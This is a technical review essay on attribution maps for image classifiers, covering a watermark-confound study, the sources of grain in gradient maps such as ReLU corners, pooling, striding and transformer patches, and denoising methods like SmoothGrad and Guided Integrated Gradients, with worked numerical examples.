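In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. LRP maps had highlighted the watermark, and the case became a standard argument for attribution maps. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked in *Feature salience* whether the maps would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not learned to associate it with horses.

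They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, which they call confounded, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats carried a pale, translucent logo near the top. In the balanced version, half of each class carried it. The third version had no watermarks. They split the data in five ways and trained five small networks on each split of each version. The table shows the AUC for telling dogs from cats, multiplied by 100:

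| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded images had learned to rely on the watermark, since their performance fell by 13 points when it stopped predicting the class.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods: integrated gradients, LRP with the ε-rule, LRP with the αβ-rule, Gradient SHAP and deconvolution. Gradient SHAP averages slopes at random points between a baseline and the image. Deconvolution, which is related to guided backpropagation, passes only positive signals back through the network. For comparison, they also treated the photograph itself and its Laplacian, the output of an edge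 filter, as attribution maps.

Their measure is the average absolute credit of the watermark's pixels divided by the average over the whole image. It was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, for all five methods and all three kinds of training. The next table gives the percentage of the variation in this measure that each factor explains, which is R² times 100:

| | Deconvolution | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP, ε | LRP, αβ | Edge filter | Photograph |
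|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark present or absent | 45 | 64 | 63 | 67 | 54 | 39 | 51 |
| Training, all three versions | 31 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Training, confounded or balanced | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The watermark received the most credit in networks trained without watermarks. It received slightly more credit in the networks with confounded training than in the balanced networks, but this difference explained at most 3 percent of the variation. If credit reflected the link between watermark and class, the confounded networks should have stood out. The maps also resembled the edge filter's output, and results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

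Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly highlight conspicuous structure in the test image and depend little on what the network has learned. The first part of that conclusion has strong support. An analyst can't infer from a highlighted watermark that the classifier associates it with a class, because the balanced networks produced almost the same maps without having learned that association.

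### Brightness and encoding

A second experiment in the same paper shows how much of this comes from the formulas. Clark and colleagues retrained the networks on images with inverted encoding, where 1 means black and 0 means white. The pictures and the accuracy stayed essentially the same. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule, adding the watermark now lowered its pixels' credit relative to the rest of the image. With integrated gradients, this credit fell for two kinds of training and did not visibly change for the third. Only deconvolution and the αβ-rule still gave the watermark more credit, as the edge filter did.

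The background pixel example explains this reversal. In the inverted encoding, a brightness of 0.6 becomes 0.4, and a network that computes the same score needs a weight of −2 instead of 2. An all-zero baseline now stands for white, so the credit is $-2 \times 0.4 = -0.8$, the same as with a white baseline before. The experiment in effect replaced a black baseline with a white one, and a pale watermark is close to white.

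The paper's lightness study, which used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, supports the same conclusion. The networks took hue, lightness and saturation as separate inputs. In the confounded version, half the animals were darker than normal and half the vehicles were lighter. The networks learned this shortcut too, and their AUC fell from 96.8 on confounded test images to 64.3 on balanced ones. But with every method except deconvolution, lightness got more credit in brightened photographs and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the networks were trained. Methods that multiply by the input value should behave this way, because a larger lightness value directly increases the credit.

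### What the watermark study leaves open

The claim that the maps are largely independent of the network is harder to accept. The 3 percent figure comes from pooled photographs with and without the watermark, and in the confounded and balanced networks the watermark's presence explained 61 to 70 percent of the variation. The type of training therefore accounts for roughly 5 to 10 percent of what remained. That share is still small, but half of the pooled photographs contained no watermark, and the networks hardly differed on those. Across all three kinds of training, the network's training history explained up to 31 percent of the variation.

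The credit given to the watermark in the other networks may also be faithful. The study varied whether the watermark was informative, but a faithful map shows whether the network uses it, and a network can use an uninformative watermark. A translucent logo over a dog's ear changes the ear's pixels, and a balanced network may have learned to subtract the logo, which would make the logo a suppressor. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and warn against "correcting" such a network. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, so the logo must have altered some of their scores.

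Taking absolute values can also hide whether credits add up or cancel. Two watermark pixels with credits of +1 and +1 together push the network towards "dog", while credits of +1 and −1 cancel, but both pairs have the same average absolute credit. Adding up the signed credits over the whole logo might distinguish a network that uses the logo as evidence of a dog from one that subtracts it.

The networks had only three convolutional layers, and Clark and colleagues left the attribution methods at their default settings, so larger networks and other baselines may give different results. A direct test would remove the watermark from each photograph, record the change in the score, and check whether the attribution methods gave the watermark more credit in photographs where the score changed more.

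In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found another way to remove the uncertainty about which pixels a network uses. They first trained a network on artificial images with informative objects at the centre and the edge. It reached 100 percent accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre, which showed that a network may not use every informative pixel. They then set a network's weights by hand to count pixels of certain colours, so that every counted pixel mattered equally and the correct attribution map was known. The attribution methods still disagreed with one another. DeepSHAP found the right pixels but gave positive credit to some and negative credit to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Unlike the watermark result, this difference in sign can't faithfully reflect some hidden use of the pixels.

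Attribution maps may be more useful in large numbers than one at a time. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of correcting classifiers that rely on shortcuts, including a tool that clusters the LRP maps of many images to find different decision strategies. Methods that used explanations generally worked better than those that didn't. But the clustering tool worked poorly with complex features and with datasets in which few images lacked the shortcut. The most consistent method trained the classifier on images edited to change its decision, rather than relying on attribution maps.

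## Where the noise in gradient maps comes from

Gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all use the gradient of the class score with respect to the input, so noise in the gradient can carry over into their maps. Researchers have offered five explanations for this noise and disagree about whether specks in the background, such as in the sky behind a gull, mark evidence the classifier uses.

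| Explanation | Proposed source of the specks | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful grain | The score really depends on scattered pixels or fine detail | Editing the image under the specks changes the score more than similar edits elsewhere |
| Jumping slopes | Slopes change abruptly between nearly identical images | An invisible change to the image moves the specks but hardly affects the score |
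| Saturation | The score has levelled off for the most important features | Important features look dark, and weakening them brings their slopes back |
| Irrelevant features | ReLU units pass on content that has no bearing on the decision | Uninformative pixels get slopes too |
| Pooling and striding | Layers that shrink the image send slopes back unevenly | Untrained networks have the same grain, and changing these layers reduces it |

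More than one explanation can hold for the same map. In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the noise might accurately show which pixels the classifier uses, or that it might arise because the gradient changes sharply with small changes in the input. They favoured the second explanation but acknowledged that it needed more evidence. Two years later, Kim and colleagues objected that several denoising methods relied on explanations nobody had rigorously verified, and they proposed another explanation, that the noise comes from irrelevant features.

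### Slopes that jump

A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear. Its score changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off, and there the slope jumps. Suppose the gull score depends on the brightness $x$ of one sky pixel as

$$2x + 8\max(0,\ x-0.50) - 12\max(0,\ x-0.51).$$

The slope of the score with respect to the pixel's brightness is 2 below 0.50, 10 between 0.50 and 0.51, and −2 above 0.51. The score rises by only 0.1 between 0.49 and 0.52, but the pixel's value on the map depends heavily on its exact brightness.

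Smilkov and colleagues found similar behaviour in a real classifier. They changed a photograph in small steps towards a copy with added random noise too faint for a person to see (a standard deviation of 0.01). The classifier labelled the image correctly at every step, but the slopes of the pixel they tracked changed considerably, even relative to the largest slope in the map. They tracked only one pixel in one photograph, so the result doesn't show how common such changes are.

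Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) give a theoretical reason to expect noisy gradients in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They built untrained networks that take a single number as input, with 200 ReLU units per layer, and plotted the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

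The slope at an input comes from all the paths through the network whose units are switched on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input switches on half the units in a layer and that two typical inputs have a quarter of the units on in common. Half of the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other, so the share of common paths halves at every layer. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the two slopes is

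$$\frac{1}{2^L},$$

or about 0.001 after ten layers. In ResNets, skip connections add each block's input to its output and so preserve much more of the correlation. With batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer, it falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where β scales each block's contribution. For a 100-layer ResNet, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1.

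These formulas describe untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to lessen during training. The formulas don't apply directly to two nearly identical gull photographs, which would activate mostly the same units. They also compare slopes between inputs, whereas grain is a difference between neighbouring pixels in one map. The theory makes erratic slopes plausible in deep networks without skip connections, but it is less informative about the trained ResNets used in most attribution studies.

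### Is a jagged score the same as reliance on fine detail?

For trained networks, the best evidence about ReLUs comes from Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet at two image sizes. For each dataset they kept the architecture and training settings fixed and changed only the ReLU, rounding off its corner by different amounts. They summarised the grain of each map by weighting every spatial frequency ω by its power $S(\omega)$:

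$$\text{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

Averaged over ten random starts, this measure rose on every dataset as the corner became sharper, so the sharp corner of the ReLU contributes to the noise.

Mehrpanah and colleagues go further, arguing that the grain reflects a network's reliance on high-frequency information. If so, the grain is accurate, and smoothing the map would make it less faithful to the network. But "high frequency" can refer either to how fast brightness changes across the image or to how fast the score changes as a pixel gets brighter. The invented rippled classifier is high-frequency only in the second sense, since low-pass filtering the row hardly changes its score.

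Their theorem states that when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as they are in images, a network whose score has sharp transitions also has gradient maps with more power at high spatial frequencies. The grain therefore accurately reflects how the score responds to tiny changes in brightness, but this doesn't mean that the network needs the feather bars. One could test whether it does by low-pass filtering the test photographs and checking whether networks with sharp ReLUs lose more accuracy than networks with rounded ones.

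### Saturation

Saturation explains why an important feature such as the beak can be dark in the map, but not why the sky has specks.

Rescaling can make existing specks more visible. Suppose the slopes are 10 at the beak and 0.1 in the sky. After rescaling, the sky is almost black. If saturation then reduces the beak's slope to 0.1, rescaling makes the sky as bright as the beak, even though the sky's slopes haven't changed.

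### Credit for an uninformative patch

Kim and colleagues suspected that networks pass on irrelevant features along with relevant ones. A pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if every layer has at least one active unit at the corresponding position, so a network that filtered out irrelevant features early would have clean gradient maps.

In one test, the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image was covered with the same 10 by 10 patch of random pixel values. A network trained on these images was about as accurate as one trained on the originals, but its gradient maps still had nonzero values inside the patch. The recommended check uses only the inner 8 by 8 pixels, because the first layer's filters mix the rim of the patch with the rest of the image.

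Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and most other methods that Kim and colleagues tried also assigned noticeable attribution to the patch. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and their own RectGrad, which blocks weak signals during backpropagation. They conclude that gradient maps can be misleading, but caution that this "does not imply that all noise in saliency maps correspond to irrelevant features".

A more basic problem with the experiment is that the network may respond to the patch even though it is uninformative, as with the watermark. Because the patch is the same in every training image, training does little to make the network insensitive to it. For example, a patch pixel in a linear classifier might have a brightness of 0.5 and a weight of 4. The pixel then adds 2 to every score, and a constant term of −2 cancels it. This classifier is exactly as accurate as one with a weight of 0. Its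 map shows a slope of 4 in the patch, which is faithful because raising the pixel's brightness to 1 would raise the score by 2.

A stricter test would use a patch with new random values in every image, because responding to it would cause errors during training. Changing the patch after training and recording how the score changes would show directly whether the gradients at its pixels are noise.

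### Switching off object and background features

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class. They switched off the network's intermediate activations in random order, either at the object's position or in the background, and averaged the results over 50 runs. They measured the effect on the classification margin, the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. Switching off object features lowered this margin more than switching off background features did.

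Kim and colleagues also inspected the activations by eye and saw no great difference in how often the network kept object and background features, but they left a proper count to later work. Together, these observations suggest that the network passes on many background features that contribute little to the decision.

Kim and colleagues traced how the noise builds up in a larger network, Inception v4. Background gradients were relatively small in the late layers and grew on the way back to the pixels. They attribute this growth to repeated multiplication during backpropagation. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplication also increases the object's gradients, and the background gradients must grow faster to reach a similar size.

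The experiment shows that background features mattered less on average, not that they didn't matter. An average over ten classes can hide large differences, and Moayeri and colleagues found that background noise did more harm than object noise in many individual pictures of birds and ships. Dividing the image into object and background also doesn't help explain specks on the gull's wing, since the wing is part of the object.

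### How pooling creates a pattern

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, looked for the cause of the noise in the layers that shrink the image. They first compared the spectra of attribution maps, averaged over 1,000 images. Maps from gradient methods had more power at high frequencies than maps from masking methods such as RISE, with Grad-CAM in between. This difference alone isn't evidence of noise, since masking methods can't show fine detail even when the classifier relies on it.

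The next step was to follow the gradient back through the network. A max-pooling layer divides its input into small blocks and passes on only the largest value in each, whereas average pooling passes on the mean. Take the row 9, 3, 7, 1 in blocks of two, and suppose that the score has a slope of 1 for each output:

| | Outputs | Slopes sent back | Average | Fast wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 9, 7 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |
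| Average pooling | 6, 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Max-pooling and average pooling send back the same total gradient. Average pooling spreads it evenly over each block, which creates no wave, while max-pooling gives it all to the largest value. With blocks of two, if the largest value is in the same position in every block, max-pooling creates a wave at the highest frequency the row can hold. If the row were 9, 3, 1, 7, max-pooling would send back 1, 0, 0, 1, which contains a slower wave. In a photograph, the position of the largest value varies from block to block, so max-pooling adds power at many frequencies.

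The zeros are correct for small changes but misleading for larger ones. Raising the 3 to 4 leaves the output at 9, but raising it to 12 increases the output by 3. Lowering the 9 to 1 reduces the output by only 6, because the 3 is then the largest value.

Striding can have a similar effect. The stride is the number of positions a filter moves at each step. With a stride of 2, a filter three positions wide covers positions 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it covers positions 3 and 5 twice but their neighbours only once. If all the filter's weights are 1, the slopes away from the ends alternate between 1 and 2. With a stride of 1, they would all be 3.

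### The pooling experiments

Muzellec and colleagues saw a checkerboard pattern in a ResNet-50's gradient after it passed back through a max-pooling layer, and high-frequency power jumped at each of these layers. An untrained ResNet-50 had a similar profile. With average pooling instead of max-pooling, the power was much lower.

The jumps are weak evidence because the gradient has a different size on either side of a pooling layer, and Muzellec and colleagues warn against comparing their frequency measure across that boundary. Comparing max-pooling with average pooling at the same layer gives better evidence, but in the ResNet-50 they also replaced strided convolutions with average pooling, so this experiment can't separate the two causes.

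The evidence from VGG16 is clearer because the network shrinks the image only by pooling. Max-pooling also increased the high-frequency power there and average pooling reduced it, while the trained convolutions between the pooling layers smoothed the gradient. Reducing the max-pooling stride from 2 to 1 lowered the power, but raising it to 4 made little difference.

Some power remained at the very highest frequencies even with average pooling, and Muzellec and colleagues suspect that striding causes it. Mehrpanah and colleagues saw a similar upturn in some of their spectra and suspect that their networks rely on the edges of objects. If they are right, that part of the apparent noise reflects image features the networks use.

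The result for the untrained network shows that this grain can arise without learning. The grain in a trained network could still depend on what the network has learned, since two maps can have the same amount of high-frequency power but mark different pixels.

### Can a filtered gradient predict the score?

Muzellec and colleagues offer another argument for treating the high frequencies as noise, which is that the gradient predicts the score almost as well without them. For a small change ε to an image $x$, the gradient predicts

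$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla f(x).$$

They low-pass filtered the gradient at cut-offs from 224, which leaves it unchanged, down to 5, which keeps only the lowest frequencies. They divided each prediction error by the error of the unfiltered gradient. The filtered gradients gave errors nearly as low as the original's. Errors were larger when they replaced the gradient with zeros, a shuffled copy of itself or random numbers. For ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, zeros and shuffled gradients gave errors about ten times those of the most heavily filtered gradient.

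The meaning of this result depends on how the images were changed, which the paper describes only as "different values of ε". The invented striped classifier shows why, since its weights are 11, −9, 11, −9 but its low-passed gradient is 1, 1, 1, 1.

| Change to the four pixels | Actual change in score | Predicted by full gradient | Predicted by filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
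| +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

If all the changes are smooth, the filtered gradient looks perfect for the striped classifier, even though that classifier depends mainly on the alternation between neighbouring pixels. Independent random noise at each pixel would be a better choice because it contains all frequencies equally, so it would reveal the filter's error. For the rippled classifier, the filtered gradient would predict the score better than the full gradient, provided the noise was large compared with the ripples.

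Muzellec and colleagues can't have used only uniform brightening. If they had, the shuffled gradient would have predicted the score as well as the original, because shuffling a gradient's pixels doesn't change its sum. But their changes may still have included too little fine detail.

Even with suitable changes, a small average error wouldn't rule out reliance on fine texture. If filtering doubled the error for 5 photographs in 100 and left the rest unchanged, the average would rise by only 5 percent. Those five photographs could all belong to classes that depend on texture, such as the window screens in the search for frequency shortcuts. The test also makes small changes to the whole image, but the analyst wants to know what happens when the feather bars disappear completely. Blurring the bars on the wing and measuring the score is a better way to find out.

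### Vision transformers

Filtering the gradient helped vision transformers less than convolutional networks. Muzellec and colleagues point out that transformers have no max-pooling, and suggest that something else may cause the noise in these models. Vision transformers normally use a smooth function in place of the ReLU, so the abrupt gradient jumps in piecewise linear networks don't explain their noise either.

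More recent work points to the way transformers divide images into patches. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* compares maps from two ResNets and a ViT-B/16. Only the transformer's maps have a visible patch structure, which matches its 16 by 16 pixel input patches. These maps show which parts of a training image influenced a decision about another image, but the explanation also applies to ordinary gradient maps, because those gradients pass back through the same patch step.

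Suppose a network cuts a row of four pixels into two patches and summarises each as three times the first pixel plus the second. If the score has a slope of 2 with respect to each summary, the gradient map is 6, 2, 6, 2. A real transformer computes hundreds of such summaries per patch, so the gradient in each patch mixes many learned patterns. All patches share those patterns, so the same structure can repeat across the map as a grid.

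Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, describe grid-like artefacts from both the patch step and attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different patches. They acknowledge that these patterns contribute to the model's behaviour, but consider them unhelpful for explaining a particular decision because they vary little from image to image. In the example, the grid is evidence about the model and not noise, because the first pixel of each patch does count three times as much as the second, even if an analyst explaining one gull photograph would prefer not to see it.

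They also identify a source of unstable slopes. A transformer layer in effect multiplies its input by weights that themselves depend on the input. With a single number, this is $F(x) = w(x)\,x$, and its slope has two parts:

$$F'(x) = w(x) + w'(x)\,x$$

Wróbel and colleagues argue that the second part can amplify high frequencies. Suppose $w(x) = 2 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The weight stays within 0.01 of 2, but near $x = 0.5$ the second part, $x\,w'(x) = 10x\cos(1000x)$, varies between about −5 and 5, so the slope varies between about −3 and 7. This resembles the rippled classifier, but without a ReLU.

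Their method discards the second part, which can also remove evidence. If the brightness of the sky affects the decision only by changing the weight the network gives to the wing, all of the sky's influence is in that part. Wróbel and colleagues say they want to explain the transformation the model applies to an image, not the model's sensitivity to tiny changes in it. An analyst asking whether the sky matters needs to know about both the transformation and the sensitivity.

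Swin transformers, which compute attention within small windows, may leave another pattern. *Does Explainability Transfer? (2026)* reports fine texture in their gradient maps that lines up with the windows, but only as a visual impression. Such impressions need checking, because the same study found that the square blocks in Swin's Grad-CAM maps, which might also seem to come from the windows, came from enlarging a 7 by 7 grid. Two transformers without shifted windows had the same blocks or stronger ones.

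### Which causes are established

The evidence is strongest for pooling, striding and the sharp corner of the ReLU as sources of noise, because researchers changed these parts of a network and the noise changed too. In transformers, there is a clear mechanism by which the patch grid could produce noise, but the evidence is mostly visual. Saturation occurs, but it mainly explains dark areas in the maps. The random patch shows that uninformative pixels can have nonzero gradients, but not whether the network responds to those pixels.

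Truthful grain can still be present, because grain from different sources adds up. Suppose a classifier's score is the striped classifier's score plus the two outputs of the max-pooling example. For the row 9, 3, 7, 1, its gradient map is 12, −9, 12, −9, which contains a fast wave of height 10.5. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling lowers the height only to 10, so max-pooling does add grain, but nearly all the grain in the map is truthful. Low-passing the row lowers the original classifier's score from 156 to 30.

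Replacing the pooling layers or ReLUs of the gull classifier would also create a different classifier, so it can't show what the specks mean in the original. The analyst can instead add noise too faint to see to the photograph and compute the map again. If specks move while the score stays the same, they probably come from abrupt changes in the gradient. Specks that don't move may mark evidence the classifier uses, or they may come from the stride or the patch grid. To distinguish these cases, the analyst has to smooth the fine detail under the specks and compare the effect with that of a control edit.

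## Denoising by averaging, filtering or training smoother models

Each suspected cause of grain suggests a different remedy. If the gradient changes sharply between nearly identical images, averaging it over such images should make it steadier. If pooling adds high frequencies, a low-pass filter can remove them. Training a network whose score changes more gradually should also give a steadier gradient, but unlike averaging and filtering, it replaces the gull classifier with a different one.

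### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad has three steps:

1. Copy the photograph and add an independent random number to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Compute the gradient of the same class score for this copy.
3. Repeat this $n$ times and average the gradients pixel by pixel:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

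Smilkov and colleagues preferred a σ of 10 to 20 percent of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, partly by whether the bright pixels lay on the object rather than the background. A faithful map of a classifier that relies on the sky fails that criterion. The improvement was greatest for objects in front of a uniform background, which describes the gull against a blue sky.

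The signed average is the gradient of a smoothed model, whose score for a photograph is the average score of all its noisy copies:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)], \qquad \nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)]$$

The second equation holds because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Apart from sampling error, SmoothGrad therefore gives the exact gradient of $f_\sigma$, not of the classifier.

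A function of one pixel shows why this can help. Let

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(50x).$$

The slope varies between −4 and 6, although the sine never changes the score by more than 0.1. Averaging the slope over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 multiplies its cosine term by $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004, which leaves a slope of almost exactly 1. This is a much better guide to the effect of changing the pixel from black to white, which raises the score by about 1.

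This figure assumes an unlimited number of copies. The individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the average of 50 copies is typically off by about 0.5, and reducing the error to 0.1 takes 1,250 copies. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a proof that SmoothGrad's error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of copies. Running SmoothGrad twice with different random numbers shows how much of the remaining grain comes from sampling.

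SmoothGrad averages over similar images, not over neighbouring pixels, so it leaves the striped classifier's map unchanged.

Wróbel and colleagues also average over noisy copies, but they first discard the part of the gradient that comes from changes in a transformer's weights. Averaging can't restore any evidence lost with that part.

### How the noise level changes the map

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) uses a frequency analysis to explain why SmoothGrad maps depend on the noise level σ. Frequency here describes how the score varies as one pixel gets brighter, not how brightness varies across the image. Taking the gradient scales a component of ω cycles per unit of brightness in proportion to ω, which amplifies fast variation. Averaging over the noise scales the same component by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$, which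 suppresses fast variation. Together, the two steps form a band-pass filter that favours a middle range of frequencies, and that range depends on σ.

For the signed average, this filter peaks at $\omega = 1/(2\pi\sigma)$, which is 1.6 cycles per unit of brightness for a σ of 0.1 and 0.8 for a σ of 0.2. The sine in the example has about 8 cycles per unit, far above either peak.

Changing σ can therefore reverse the order of two pixels. Suppose pixel A has a constant slope of 2, while pixel B has a slope of $5\cos(10x)$ and happens to be at its peak of 5:

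| Noise level σ | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.7 |

With pixel values between 0 and 1, both non-zero noise levels are within the recommended 10 to 20 percent, but pixel B is brighter than pixel A at one level and darker at the other. Neither map is wrong, because they describe changes of different sizes.

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose either choosing σ mathematically, so that the filter matches the classifier's frequencies as closely as possible, or combining maps from several noise levels. They note that their "optimal" level extracts the most information, whether or not a person would find it relevant. For a single photograph, printing the maps at two or three noise levels is simpler, and it shows the reader which parts change with the level.

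In transformers, noise may also move the bright spots. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a study of weather forecasting models, notes that earlier theory treats noise as changing the height of the attribution at each location, and argues that attention layers can also shift the attribution's position. If a spot of height 4 falls on each of four neighbouring pixels equally often, the average is 1 at each pixel. The averaged map then looks like weak reliance on a wide area, although each noisy copy had strong attribution at a single pixel.

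### Added noise hides fine texture first

SmoothGrad adds white noise, which is equally strong at all spatial frequencies. Photographs usually have much less energy at high frequencies than at low ones, so the noise obscures fine detail first.

Suppose neighbouring bars on the gull's feathers differ in brightness by 0.1, the wing differs from the sky by 0.3, and σ is 0.15. The noise in the difference between two single pixels has a standard deviation of 0.21, twice the contrast of the bars. To detect the wing's outline, a network can compare the average of 100 wing pixels with the average of 100 sky pixels. The noise in that difference has a standard deviation of only 0.02, and the contrast between wing and sky is 14 times as large. A network can also pool evidence over many bars, but thin bars provide much less evidence to pool.

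If the classifier has a unit that responds only to regular bars, the noise may switch that unit off in nearly every copy. Its slope is zero in those copies, so the feather bars look dark in the averaged map. The map correctly describes the smoothed model, in which the bars play almost no part, but it is misleading about the original classifier. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that SmoothGrad's cleaner look might come from noise affecting some textures more than others.

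The striped classifier doesn't have this problem, because it responds to the alternation without first having to detect it. For a real network, the analyst can check by smoothing the bars in the photograph and comparing the scores of the smoothed and unsmoothed versions, with and without the same added noise. If smoothing lowers the score a lot without noise but hardly at all with noise, the SmoothGrad map understates the classifier's reliance on texture.

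### VarGrad and SquareGrad

VarGrad and SquareGrad use the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad. VarGrad takes the variance of each pixel's slope across the copies, and SquareGrad takes the average of the squared slopes. SquareGrad therefore equals VarGrad plus the square of the SmoothGrad value.

In the sine example, SmoothGrad gives 1, VarGrad 12.5 and SquareGrad 13.5. Averaging the absolute slopes gives about 3.2. Only the signed average is the gradient of the smoothed model, so analysts should state whether they took absolute values before or after averaging.

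The difference is plainer still for the striped and rippled classifiers. The table assumes that the ripple is a sine wave and the noise is much wider than one of its cycles:

| | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | SquareGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 11, −9, 11, −9 | 11, −9, 11, −9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 121, 81, 121, 81 |
| Rippled | 11, −9, 11, −9 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 51, 51, 51, 51 |

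VarGrad measures how much a slope varies, not how much the pixel matters, so it leaves the striped classifier's map blank even though that classifier depends heavily on every pixel. VarGrad still does well in benchmarks on real networks, possibly because ReLU units switch on and off mostly where the picture contains something the network responds to, which makes slopes vary most in the important regions. This overlap depends on the network and may not hold in the sky behind a gull.

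Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend squaring the slopes so that positive and negative values can't cancel. According to their formula, adding noise should also suppress fast variation in the squared slopes, but in the sine example the ripple still contributes 12.5 of the average squared slope of 13.5, however wide the noise. If rapidly changing slopes are the problem, squaring them doesn't remove it.

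### Dropping pixels instead of adding noise

*Sampling Matters in Explanations* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2025) objects that noisy copies don't look like natural images. It proposes setting each pixel to zero with a probability of about 0.7, computing the gradient, and averaging the gradients' absolute values over many such copies. It argues that photographs are so redundant that a minority of the pixels still shows the object. In a ResNet-50, the late-layer representations of these copies were closer to those of natural images than the representations of noisy copies were.

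Randomly dropping pixels also adds strong noise. If a pixel with a brightness of 0.6 is kept with probability 0.3, its average brightness is 0.18 and its standard deviation is about 0.27, compared with 0.15 in the SmoothGrad example. The average contrast of the feather bars also shrinks to 30 percent, from 0.1 to 0.03. The method should therefore hide fine texture more thoroughly than SmoothGrad.

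Luo and colleagues scored the maps by their mutual information with the photograph, which measures how much the map reveals about the photograph. A high score doesn't establish that a map explains the classifier, because a copy of the photograph would score perfectly without any classifier. They also chose the dropping probability partly because it maximised this score.

Their most useful result is that a ResNet-50's SmoothGrad maps got worse after they fine-tuned it on images with random noise and altered brightness. They conclude that the network had learned to ignore the noise. Smilkov and colleagues had found the opposite, that training with noise made the maps cleaner and that adding SmoothGrad cleaned them further. Both groups judged these maps by appearance. Neither tested which cues the network used after the extra training, although a network that has learned to ignore fine texture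 should have a different map.

### Changing the path of integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also averages slopes, along a path from a baseline to the photograph. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) traced some of the method's noise to that path. A straight path brightens all the pixels together and can pass through half-faded images where the score is very sensitive to irrelevant pixels. In one example, the score had almost stopped changing after the first 30 percent of the path, but the slopes of individual pixels stayed large. These slopes don't always cancel, because they are similar from one step to the next.

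Guided Integrated Gradients chooses the path as it goes:

1. Start from the baseline and compute every pixel's slope.
2. Among the pixels that haven't reached their final value, pick the 10 percent with the smallest absolute slopes.
3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the photograph, and credit each with its slope times the distance moved.
4. Recompute the slopes and repeat until every pixel has arrived.

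The credits still add up to the photograph's score minus the baseline's score. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps for one image can't run in parallel. Pixels that match the baseline never change, so black wingtips still get no credit when the baseline is black.

Two invented scores show when the new path helps. Let $b$ be a beak pixel and $s$ a sky pixel, both 0 in the baseline and 1 in the photograph:

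| Score | Straight path: beak, sky | Guided path: beak, sky | Loss when the sky pixel is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b + 6bs(1-b)$ | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| $b + bs$ | 1.5, 0.5 | 2, 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the sky affects the output only while the beak is half faded in. The straight path assigns all the attribution to the sky, even though removing the sky from the photograph doesn't change the output. The guided path changes the sky first, while the output's slope with respect to it is still zero, and correctly assigns all the attribution to the beak.

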